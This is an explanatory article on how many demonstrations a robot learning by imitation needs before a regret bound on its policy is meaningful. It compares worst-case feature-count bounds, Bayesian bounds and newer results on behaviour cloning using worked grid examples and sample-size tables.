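# How many demonstrations a robot needs before a confidence bound on its performance is meaningful

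## What a performance bound says and when it is meaningful

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a robot learns a skill from recorded examples of a person or another expert doing the task. It suits tasks that are easier for people to do than to program. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into two main approaches. Behaviour cloning trains the robot to copy the expert's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a numerical score that would explain the expert's behaviour, then computes the behaviour that scores best.

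Either way, the robot ends up with a rule for acting, and its owner would like to know how badly that rule might perform before the robot lifts a patient or drives a car. A performance bound gives an upper limit on the loss and a stated probability that the limit is correct. The limit usually falls as demonstrations accumulate, so the number needed depends on how low the limit has to be and on what the stated probability means.

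### A robot on a small grid

As an example, suppose a robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts in the top left cell, which is grass, and its goal is the top right cell. The top middle cell is mud, and the bottom row is all grass. The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies. In each state it chooses an *action*: up, down, left or right, where a move off the edge leaves it in place. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *reward function* scores each state from the demonstrator's point of view, say −1 for grass, −5 for mud and 0 for the goal, where the task ends. The robot sees only what the demonstrator does, not these scores.

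The *value* of a policy is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight route through the mud has value −1 − 0.9 × 5 = −5.5. The detour along the bottom row has value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44, and is the best policy on this grid. (If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, value means the average over possible journeys.) *Regret* is the value of the best policy minus the value of the robot's policy, both calculated with the true reward. A robot that drives through the mud has a regret of about 2.06.

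Raw regret is hard to interpret because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the regret by ten, without changing anyone's behaviour. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) therefore divide regret by the gap in performance between the best policy and one that picks actions at random. The *normalised regret* on the small grid is as follows.

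| Policy | Value | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour over grass | −3.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight through the mud | −5.50 | 2.06 | 0.27 |
| Random moves | −11.11 | 7.67 | 1 |
| Enter the mud and stay there | −46.00 | 42.56 | 5.55 |

The last row shows that 1 is not a ceiling. A policy that is steadily wrong does worse than a random one.

Suppose that a perfect demonstrator takes the detour. The robot can infer that mud costs more than 2.71, since at any lower cost the straight route would have been better, but it cannot tell whether the cost is 3 or 300. The difference is harmless on this grid. On a map where the detour crosses seven grass cells, however, the break-even cost is about 5.2, and the robot does not know which route to take. This difficulty is general. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) points out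 that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. The robot therefore cannot calculate its regret exactly and can at best bound it.

### What the guarantee costs

The usual guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, regret is at most ε. The tolerance ε is the largest regret the user will accept, and δ is the permitted chance that the procedure produces a false statement. Fixing any two of ε, δ and the number of demonstrations, m, determines the third.

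*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the half-width of the textbook confidence interval for an average as zσ/√N, where N is the number of observations, σ is the noise in each one and z grows with the confidence level. Halving the width takes four times the data, while going from 95% to 99% confidence at the same width takes only about 73% more, because z rises from 1.96 to 2.58. The same fourfold increase appears in Trinh and colleagues' calculations for an older bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. In grid tasks at 95% confidence, that bound requires 406,014 demonstrations for a normalised regret of 0.2 and 1,624,056 for 0.1.

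Rare situations set a different limit. Suppose an important situation, such as a patient having a particular back injury, arises in 3% of tasks. The probability that a hundred independent demonstrations all miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or nearly 5%. A robot with no other information then wouldn't know what to do in that situation, so no valid guarantee at 95% confidence can rule out the resulting loss. At 99% confidence, a situation that arises in about 4.5% of tasks could go unseen; with a thousand demonstrations at 95% confidence, that figure falls to 0.3%. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses this idea to prove that m demonstrations can leave regret of order log(1/δ)/m undetected at confidence level 1 − δ.

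### Two tests of a meaningful bound

A bound can be true but *vacuous*, meaning that the user learns nothing from it that they didn't know before any data was collected. The first check is therefore whether the bound is below the largest loss the task allows.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes an experiment on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight kinds of terrain, whose costs the robot had to infer. The absolute values of the eight terrain weights add up to 1, so the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these differences add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no policy can have a regret above 10. Yet a 95% confidence bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire was 142.59 after one demonstration, 63.77 after five and 47.53 after nine. The bound is inversely proportional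 to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it would first fall below 10 at about the 204th.

A bound that passes that test must also fall below the user's tolerance. The Syed and Schapire bound takes roughly 20,300 demonstrations to reach a regret of 1. Brown and Niekum's own bound, which rests on stronger assumptions, averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, so a user with a tolerance of 1 could stop after one demonstration, while a tolerance of 0.2 would require more than five. No formula supplies the tolerance, which has to come from the task and the people it affects. Trinh and colleagues tried normalised tolerances from 0.1 to 0.5 and judged anything above half the regret of a random policy unreasonable.

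Both tests assume that the bound is correct about as often as its confidence level states. A bound can easily meet this condition by being loose. In the same experiment, the Syed and Schapire bound on regret was never too low and Brown and Niekum's was correct in 98% of trials, but a bound of one million would also have been correct every time.

### Two meanings of 95%

The words "95% confidence" have a frequentist reading and a Bayesian one, and the two lead to very different demands for data.

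On the frequentist reading, the demonstrator's true reward is fixed and the demonstrations are random. If one repeatedly collected new sets of demonstrations and computed a 95% bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would hold. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) traces this definition to Jerzy Neyman and stresses that the percentage describes the procedure, not any single result. Its simplest example is a procedure that draws two numbers from a population and gives an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% procedure for estimating the mean of any continuous population, even though anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean. A robot could similarly meet the definition by reporting the largest possible regret as its bound 95% of the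 time and a meaningless number otherwise.

A frequentist bound therefore does not give a 95% probability that this robot, with these demonstrations, is within its limit. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that even the long-run 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, and that assigning a probability to a particular interval requires a further assumption, a prior. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that people misread the 95% as such a probability in every population researchers have investigated, including people with long experience.

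The Bayesian reading does give a probability for the case at hand. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution over reward functions before any demonstration, and adds a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Combining these with the demonstrations gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution over reward functions. In the small grid, suppose the robot considers only two possible penalties for mud, 2 and 5, and gives each a probability of one half. Suppose also that the demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The *rationality parameter* β is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator.

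With β = 1, a demonstrator at the start sets off on the detour 46% of the time if mud costs 5, and 21% of the time if it costs 2. Observing this choice once raises the probability of the higher cost from 50% to 69%, and observing it four times raises it to 96%. A robot that takes the detour has no regret if mud costs 5 and a regret of 0.64 if it costs 2. The 95% bound on its regret is therefore 0.64 after one, two or three demonstrations, and zero after four. The number of demonstrations needed changes with the assumptions, even if the demonstrator behaves identically. With β = 3, two would have been enough, while with β = 1 and a prior of only 10% on the higher cost, it would have taken seven.

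Bayesian work can use few demonstrations because it accepts a weaker guarantee. Haußmann and colleagues note that Bayesian intervals do not in general guarantee frequentist coverage, so a 95% interval may be wrong much more than 5% of the time for some particular true reward. A mistaken model of the demonstrator can also produce a false bound that passes both tests. In Brown and Niekum's experiments, simulated demonstrators acted at random a fifth of the time. When the robot assumed a very reliable demonstrator, its bounds became tighter and often fell below the true regret.

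The method also uses two percentages that are easy to confuse. The first is the level α of the *value-at-risk*, which is the regret that the robot stays at or below with probability α under the posterior. The second is the 95% confidence level for the computer's estimate of the value-at-risk, which is calculated from a finite number of simulated reward functions. Neither percentage guarantees how often the bound would hold across repeated sets of demonstrations.

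### Demonstrations and test runs

Fifty demonstrations of pouring ice can teach a robot the task, but they show only that the person can pour ice. Measuring the robot's performance requires *test runs*. A test run is one trial of the finished policy, scored as a success or failure or by a number.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, studied the second kind of data. Their robot had learned by behaviour cloning to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They ran it 50 times in each of two new settings. It succeeded 38 times where no other object was red and 4 times where another red object was in view. From these counts alone, they calculated with 95% confidence that the success rates were at least 64.1% and 3.5%. The calculation uses neither the number of demonstrations nor the learning method. It requires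 the test runs to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no run influences another and that conditions stay the same throughout. Someone must also score each run, whereas a bound from demonstrations has to work without a specified reward. If the owner retrains the robot after a disappointing result, the old test runs don't measure the new policy.

The number of demonstrations, m, is ambiguous because papers count different things as one demonstration. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines a demonstration as a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, but notes that some methods split trajectories into single state-action pairs. In Brown and Niekum's grids, one demonstration is a trajectory of 100 steps, while Trinh and colleagues count single demonstrated states in theirs. Nine demonstrations in one paper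 may therefore contain as many recorded actions as 900 in another, though 100 consecutive steps of one trajectory are far from 100 independent pieces of evidence.

### What the robot does not know

After a robot is trained, three things are uncertain: what the demonstrator wants, how well the robot has learned to do it, and whether the robot will work in a place similar to where it was trained. Informative demonstrations reduce the first uncertainty. Test runs measure how well the policy performs, provided that the score reflects what the demonstrator wants.

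More data from the same conditions does not show whether the robot will later work in similar ones. Haußmann and colleagues class a change of conditions as a systematic uncertainty, which persists however large the original dataset grows, and they warn that most methods of estimating uncertainty are reliable only for i.i.d. data. People are poor at guessing which changes matter. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues found that changing the colour of the can and the floor badly hurt a policy for handling cans, while changing the colour of a cube did little harm to a policy for lifting it. The robot's own actions can also change the conditions it faces. Gammelli and colleagues describe how a cloned policy's small errors carry it into states that the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors.

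Regret is also limited because it is an average, which can be low even when a policy occasionally does something terrible. If a policy is perfect except for an accident that reduces its return by 100 in one run out of a thousand, its regret is only 0.1. Bounds based on average behaviour can miss such accidents. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the robot one demonstration of safe driving, then bounded the regret of several ready-made policies by comparing the average time each spent in each lane and in collisions. A policy that never hit another car received a bound of 5.51. One that steered into other cars on purpose received 4.11, and so looked safer, because its use of the lanes was closer to the demonstrator's and collisions took up little of the total time.

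## Worst-case bounds from the demonstrator's average behaviour

The bound that favoured a dangerous driver in Brown and Niekum's simulator belongs to a family of methods that dates from 2004. These methods measure the average time the demonstrator spends in each kind of situation, then look for a robot policy with similar averages. If the averages are close enough, the robot does nearly as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's reward is. The robot therefore needs enough demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's averages accurately.

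### Feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k *features*. A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot can read off the state, such as 1 if a car is in the left lane and 0 otherwise. The robot knows the features but not the weights. To fix the scale of the reward, Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1.

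The *feature count* of a policy is the total amount of a feature it meets on an average journey, with later steps discounted in the same way as later rewards. On the small grid with γ = 0.9, the detour has a count of 3.44 for grass and 0 for mud, while the straight route has 1 for grass and 0.9 for mud. Multiplying these counts by the rewards of −1 and −5 gives back the values of −3.44 and −5.5. (Dividing both rewards by six satisfies the condition on the weights, and reduces the regret of the straight route from 2.06 to 0.34.)

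Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value under every possible set of weights, so a robot that matches the demonstrator's counts doesn't need to find the right weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works in rounds, each time finding the weights under which the demonstrator most outperforms all the policies found so far, then computing the best policy for those weights and adding it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a small advantage. The robot can then use a mixture of the collected policies, picking one at random at the start of each run.

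### Deriving the number of demonstrations

The robot has to estimate the demonstrator's counts from m recorded trajectories. Suppose there are four features, γ is 0.95, and the user wants to be within ε = 0.1 of the demonstrator's value with 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05.

Abbeel and Ng allow half the tolerance, ε/2, for errors in the estimated counts and half for imperfect matching by the algorithm. They treat the k counts as a point in k-dimensional space, so the estimated point must lie within ε/2 of the true one. The distance between two points is at most √k times the largest difference in any one coordinate, so estimating each count to within ε/(2√k), or 0.025 in the example, is enough.

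No count can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 20. Multiplying the counts by 1 − γ therefore puts them between 0 and 1, and the permitted error becomes τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k), or 0.00125.

The next step uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If m independent observations all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). This holds for any distribution within that range. The probability that at least one of the k estimates misses is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities (the *union bound*), which is 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Requiring this to be at most δ gives m ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²), and substituting for τ gives Abbeel and Ng's result:

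m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

In the example, the first factor is 8/0.005² = 320,000 and the second is ln 160 ≈ 5.075, so the robot needs 1,624,056 demonstrations.

Each demonstration is a whole trajectory, which in principle never ends. Abbeel and Ng cut trajectories off once the remaining rewards can add at most ε to the error. In the example, that happens after 104 steps, so the full dataset would contain about 169 million steps.

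The guarantee compares the robot with the demonstrator, so the robot's regret is at most ε if the demonstrator is optimal, and at most ε plus the demonstrator's own regret otherwise.

### Why the number is so large

Changing one setting at a time in the example shows what each costs.

| Setting | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| k = 4, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 | 1,624,056 |
| Tolerance ε raised to 0.2 | 406,014 |
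| Confidence raised to 99% | 2,139,076 |
| Eight features | 3,691,726 |
| γ = 0.9 | 406,014 |
| γ = 0.99 | 40,601,391 |

Cutting the permitted chance of error by a factor of five requires only 32% more data. The tolerance and the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, have a larger effect. The data required grows with the square of the horizon and the inverse square of the tolerance.

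Under any single reward function in this framework, the best and worst states differ by at most 1 per step, as on Brown and Niekum's grids. Regret therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 20, even though rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, because no single reward function covers that whole range. The product ε(1 − γ) is thus the tolerance as a share of the largest possible regret, which is 0.5% in the example. A tolerance of 10% would require 4,061 demonstrations, whatever the horizon.

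Solving the formula for ε gives a bound of √(2k·ln(2k/δ)/m)/(1 − γ). This is below the largest possible regret only if m is greater than 2k·ln(2k/δ), so with four features at 95% confidence, the bound is vacuous for the first 40 demonstrations.

Much of the remaining demonstration requirement comes from worst-case assumptions. The guarantee must hold for every set of weights, including one that puts all the weight on the robot's least accurately estimated feature, even if the demonstrator's choices make those weights implausible. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the greatest possible variance in observations between 0 and 1, but real feature counts often vary much less. If a perfect demonstrator always starts in the same cell of a grid where moves never fail, and always takes the same route, a single demonstration gives the exact counts, yet the formula still requires 1,624,056.

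Abbeel and Ng's experiments suggest how far the formula can overstate the number of demonstrations needed in practice. They used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each, and set γ to 0.99. Moves failed 30% of the time. The robot came close to the expert's performance after only a few sampled trajectories, and needed fewer still when it knew in advance which regions carried a reward. For 64 features at 95% confidence, the formula gives a vacuous bound with fewer than 1,005 demonstrations and requires 100,452 to guarantee a regret of at most 10% of the maximum.

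They also taught a simulated car five driving styles, each from a single two-minute demonstration, and judged that it imitated all five. With 15 features, the bound would have been vacuous with 191 or fewer demonstrations. They had no true reward to score the driving against, so they could not measure regret.

### A version for many features

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, made the adversary explicit. They describe learning as a game in which the robot chooses a policy and the environment chooses the weights, trying to make the robot do as badly as possible compared with the demonstrator. If all other approximation errors are zero, their requirement is

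m ≥ 18/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Syed and Schapire bound the error in each count separately, which avoids the factor of √k from the distance calculation. But their constant is larger, because their theorem limits each source of error to a third of the tolerance, which requires nine times as much data, and because their features range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

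The newer formula has a factor of 18 where the older one has 2k, so it requires more demonstrations when there are fewer than nine features. With four features, it raises the requirement from 1,624,056 demonstrations to 3,654,126. With the 64 features of Abbeel and Ng's grids, it lowers the requirement for a regret within 10% of the maximum from 100,452 to 14,126. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis of the sample size also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and Brown and Niekum use it that way.

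The data would allow a smaller constant than either 2k or 18. Suppose the robot could compute exactly the policy that minimises the largest gap between its counts and the estimated counts. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the demonstrator's policy has a gap of at most ε/2 from the estimates. The robot's policy then does too, so it is within ε of the true counts. With features between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement with 2 in place of 2k or 18. The example would then need 406,014 demonstrations, still far too many for a person to record.

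The calculation also changes a result from the previous section. The published values of Syed and Schapire's bound on Brown and Niekum's nine-by-nine grids, starting at 142.59 after one demonstration, match the formula for γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, not the stated settings of γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. With the stated settings, the bound is 101.9 after one demonstration and falls below 10, the largest possible regret, at the 104th demonstration instead of the 204th. Abbeel and Ng's older formula would give a slightly lower bound after one demonstration, 96.1, because these grids have only eight features.

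The two methods differ more importantly in how they handle bad demonstrators. A robot that matches the demonstrator's feature counts performs close to the demonstrator's level, even when that level is poor. Syed and Schapire's weights are never negative, so the designer has to define each feature such that more of it is better. The robot can then outperform a demonstrator who neglects a feature the designer has marked as good.

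In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the demonstrator's 2.23 collisions per second, while Syed and Schapire's method had none. Syed and Schapire's method also learned to drive without collisions when it had no demonstrations, because the feature definitions already specified what to avoid. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but the robot then imitates the demonstrator.

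Both formulas assume that the features capture the reward exactly. If the weighted features can miss the true reward by up to r in some state, Syed and Schapire's theorem subtracts 2r/(1 − γ) from the tolerance before calculating the sample size. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, an error of 0.0025 per step uses up the whole tolerance, and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many demonstrations there are. Both formulas also assume that the robot knows how its actions change the world. If it has to learn this from the demonstrations as well, the number of demonstrations that Syed and Schapire's theorem requires grows with the cube of the number of states.

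### Raw regret and normalised regret

Trinh and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with these two formulas in a table of required demonstrations. For a normalised regret of 0.1, the table gives 1,624,056 and 3,654,126 for the two formulas, the same numbers calculated above with ε = 0.1.

However, ε in the formulas is raw regret. A normalised regret of 0.1 equals a raw regret of 0.1 only when the gap in value between the best policy and a random one is 1. For other gaps, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives very different answers.

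| Gap between best and random policy | Raw regret equal to a normalised 0.1 | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 6,496,223 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,624,056 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 64,963 |
| 10 | 1 | 16,241 |
| 20 | 2 | 4,061 |

The last row shows the largest gap possible under Abbeel and Ng's assumptions, and its requirement is 400 times smaller than the tabulated one. Trinh and colleagues instead scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which Abbeel and Ng's proof also covers. With this scaling, on a grid where each cell has one of four terrains, the gap can reach 28.3 and the requirement can fall to 2,031.

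The gap depends on the unknown reward, so the robot can't tell which row applies. The gap can also be arbitrarily close to zero, so these formulas give no fixed number of demonstrations that guarantees a normalised regret of 0.1 for every reward. Each figure in the table is correct for one gap and could be far too high or too low for another.

The table also mixes units. Abbeel and Ng count whole trajectories, while a demonstration in Trinh and colleagues' grids is the correct action in a single cell. Their grids have 25 cells, so a perfect demonstrator could show the whole best policy in 25 demonstrations. Even the most favourable figure, 2,031, is about 80 full trajectories per cell. The worst-case formulas are impractical for this task however the figures are read, but because the units differ, the table doesn't measure by how much.

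### The largest gap in any one feature

The formulas above give the number of demonstrations to collect before training. Brown and Niekum use the same idea to evaluate an existing policy, however it was produced. They compare the demonstrator's feature counts with the robot's and find the reward weights for which the difference would cause the largest loss in performance. If the absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, the worst choice puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap. The size of that gap is the *worst-case feature-count bound*.

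On the small grid, suppose the demonstrator takes the detour and the robot drives straight through the mud. The counts differ by 2.44 for grass and 0.9 for mud, so the bound is 2.44. Abbeel and Ng's distance would give 2.60. The true regret, with weights on the same scale, is only 0.34. It could reach 2.44 only if the demonstrator received a reward of 1 for every step on grass and were indifferent to mud. The demonstration rules this reward out, because a demonstrator with that reward would stay on the grass for ever instead of going to the goal. The bound still allows for it because it depends only on the averages, not on the choices behind them. Bayesian bounds, which give little weight to such rewards, were much tighter in Brown and Niekum's experiments.

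The ranking in the driving simulator was misleading for the same reason. Like the demonstrator, a third policy stayed on the road and changed lanes at random, but it ignored other cars. It averaged 13.65 collisions and received the best bound, 1.93.

Brown and Niekum compute the bound as if the estimated counts were exact, with no allowance for sampling error. On their grids, where the largest possible regret is 10, an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence would add 17.0 to the bound after one demonstration and 5.7 after nine. Even without this allowance, the bound was never too low in 200 random grids with perfect demonstrators. Assuming the worst possible weights evidently left enough slack to cover the sampling error in those experiments, but they don't guarantee that it always will.

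The bound needs full trajectories because a feature count is a total over a whole trajectory. A recording that stops halfway omits the later part of the total, and a single state-action pair gives no total at all. The trajectories must also start from the right mixture of places. In an example from Brown and Niekum's paper on safety bounds, there were several possible starting cells, and the worst-case bound did not settle until the robot had seen a demonstration from each. A third demonstration was necessary even though the first two had already made the best policy clear.

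The demonstrator must also be optimal, because the bound measures how far the robot's behaviour is from the demonstrator's, not from the best behaviour. If a careless demonstrator drives through the mud and the robot copies the route exactly, every gap is zero, so the bound is zero too, but the robot's regret is 0.34. More demonstrations of the same mistake would leave the bound at zero.

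## How fast any guarantee from demonstrations can tighten

Abbeel and Ng's formula and Syed and Schapire's both require four times as many demonstrations whenever the user halves the tolerance. A better method might need fewer, or the demonstrations might not contain enough information for any method to do better. Theorists settle such questions by comparing two bounds. An *upper bound* is a number of demonstrations that suffices for one particular method. A *lower bound* is a number below which every possible method fails on at least one problem. If the two agree up to a constant factor, only further assumptions or another kind of data can reduce the requirement by more than that factor.

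As in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, ε here is the most by which the robot's value may fall short of the demonstrator's.

### One decision and a list of possible rewards

In the simplest case, the robot sees a situation and makes a single choice, such as where to grip an object, and the task ends. The robot has a list of N reward functions that is guaranteed to include the demonstrator's. Each function scores every choice between 0 and 1. A demonstration consists of one situation and the demonstrator's choice in it.

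Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, devised a method for this case. It assumes that every choice is either right or wrong and that the demonstrator is always right. The robot starts by giving each reward function on the list a weight of 1. In each new situation, it adds up the weights of the reward functions under which each choice would be right, makes the choice with the highest total, and then looks at what the demonstrator chose. It deletes every reward function under which the demonstrator's choice would be wrong, and doubles the weight of any remaining ones under which its own choice would be wrong.

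The robot makes at most log₂N mistakes, however many situations it meets, even though it never finds out whether it was right. With 1,000 reward functions, that is at most nine mistakes. Because the robot picks the choice with the most weight behind it, the weight it adds by doubling never exceeds the weight it deletes, so the total never rises above N. The true reward function is never deleted, and its weight doubles at every mistake, which can happen at most log₂N times before its weight would exceed that total. A majority vote without the doubling can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

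If the situations come independently from one source, the robot's average shortfall is then proportional to (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m, and the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε (the *fast rate*). With an imperfect demonstrator, one choice isn't enough evidence to delete a reward function, so the robot can only shift the weights gradually, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε² (the *slow rate*). The table gives both requirements for N = 1,000 at 95% confidence, without constant factors.

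| Tolerance ε | Optimal demonstrator | Imperfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 990 |
| 0.05 | 198 | 3,961 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 99,035 |

The constants matter in practice. With those in Joshi and colleagues' theorem, the requirements at a tolerance of 0.05 are 3,096 and about 750,000.

### Why imperfect demonstrators cost so much

In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chandramauli Chakraborty and Cong Ma proved in September 2026 that no method can avoid the slow rate in general. Their example has a single situation and two possible choices, only one of which is right. If the demonstrator were always right, one demonstration would be enough. If the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, a robot that picks at random is right half the time and falls short of the demonstrator by 0.1. To come within 0.05, the robot has to work out which choice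 the demonstrator favours, which takes about 65 demonstrations for 95% confidence. If the demonstrator is right only 51% of the time and the tolerance is 0.005, it takes about 6,800, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

With perfect demonstrators, the remaining difficulty is rare situations that no demonstration covers, and these produce the 1/ε. If a system can offer two choices and its user takes the better one, this is the only difficulty even with a poor demonstrator. In the example, the system offers both a and b and never has to estimate the bias. Chakraborty and Ma proved that two choices restore the fast rate for every demonstrator, though a robot arm can usually carry out only one.

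Between the extremes, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the demonstrator's own regret, Δ. The number is proportional to 1/ε + Δ/ε², so a regret no larger than the tolerance, ε, at most doubles it. In the table's setting, with ε = 0.05, a regret of 0.05 raises the number from about 200 to 400. A regret of 0.4, like that of the demonstrator who is right 60% of the time, raises it to about 1,800.

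Chakraborty and Ma's lower bound covers values of ε and δ up to 1/64, and it matches the upper bound when the list of rewards is long enough or the confidence is high enough. The table's figures therefore show how the requirement grows, not exact minimums.

### Errors that compound

Most robot tasks take many steps, and the simplest way to learn them is behaviour cloning. Its guarantees usually assume that the demonstrator's policy is on a known list, which can be a much stronger assumption than that the reward is on one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a task in which every choice is acceptable. A robot that knows this can perform perfectly without demonstrations, but if there are infinitely many situations, no number of demonstrations will teach it how often the demonstrator makes each choice.

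A cloned policy's mistakes can also affect the rest of the task. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose that the robot picks a wrong action with probability p at each step, that the task has H steps worth up to 1 each, and that the robot earns nothing after its first mistake. A mistake at the first step then loses up to H, a first mistake at the second step loses up to H − 1, and so on. The average loss is at most about pH². With p = 0.1%, the loss is 0.055 over ten steps and 4.9 over a hundred, so it grows nearly ninetyfold when the task is ten times as long. A robot that could recover after each mistake would lose only 0.1 over the hundred steps.

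In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked whether behaviour cloning causes this growth. They point out that Ross and Bagnell's example doesn't answer the question, because a cloned policy has no loss on it after a single demonstration. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, S, where the right action in one state gives no information about the right action in another and may change from step to step. Each demonstration is a whole trajectory.

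In this setting, behaviour cloning has an average loss of order SH²/m if the expert always acts the same way in a given state at a given step. No method does better in the worst case, even if the robot can ask the expert what to do during its own attempts. The robot has to guess in states the expert never showed, and a wrong guess may lead somewhere it can't get back from.

For a grid of 25 cells, a task of 20 steps and a tolerance of 2, which is a tenth of the largest possible total, the formula gives 5,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. A robot that already knows how its actions change the world can plan to stay near the states the expert showed it. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method that reduces H² to H^1.5, which lowers the 5,000 to about 1,100. These results concern the average loss over many sets of demonstrations, so they have no confidence level.

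### When the length of the task stops mattering

A robot that treats each step as a separate problem throws away information if the same rule applies throughout. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning that chooses, from a known list of policies Π, the one that gives the highest probability to all the demonstrated actions. If the demonstrator's policy is on the list and involves no randomness, then with confidence 1 − δ the loss is at most

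8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/m

where |Π| is the number of policies on the list and R is the largest total reward for the task. The number of steps does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies and a task that simply succeeds or fails, so that R = 1, a tolerance of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 1,696 demonstrations, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts journeys with a disagreement instead of individual mistakes. Until the robot first does something the demonstrator would not have done, the two are on the same journey. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same on the robot's journeys as on the demonstrator's, where it can be measured from the training data. Disagreement lowers a journey's total reward by at most R. If each step can earn a reward, R grows with the task length H, so the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed tolerance grows in proportion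 to H rather than H².

This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues. When the robot has to learn a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of the number of possible policies, ln|Π|, is proportional to H, so the second factor of H returns. Robots that use one neural network for the whole task avoid this. Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the normalised loss for a given number of demonstrations did not grow as the task got longer.

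Human demonstrators rarely act the same way twice. Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's policy is random, the slow rate replaces the fast one, and that with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is again proportional to H². The slow part of their bound depends on how much the demonstrator's different actions vary in value. Passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right adds nothing to it if both routes work equally well.

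Noise in the recorded actions has a similar effect. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if random errors corrupt a fixed share of the expert's actions, some tasks require a number of samples proportional to H/ε². This holds even if there are only two candidate policies, the robot knows how the errors arise, and it can question the expert while it learns.

### Continuous actions

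The argument about disagreements works for moves on a grid or buttons on a controller. Joint angles and motor forces are continuous, and a robot will almost never reproduce them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a robot can learn to come within about 1/m of a demonstrator's actions without matching any of them exactly. Every journey then contains a disagreement, so the bound above is vacuous.

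They also prove that small differences can grow exponentially, even in a *stable* system, where the effect of a push dies away if nobody intervenes. In their worst case, the error when the robot acts is at least 1.05ᴴ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. If the error on the demonstrations falls as 1/m, a task 100 steps longer needs about 130 times as many demonstrations. The result applies to policies that vary smoothly, have no memory, and add either no noise or the same noise everywhere. It holds however the robot learned the policy, so inferring a reward from the same data does not help.

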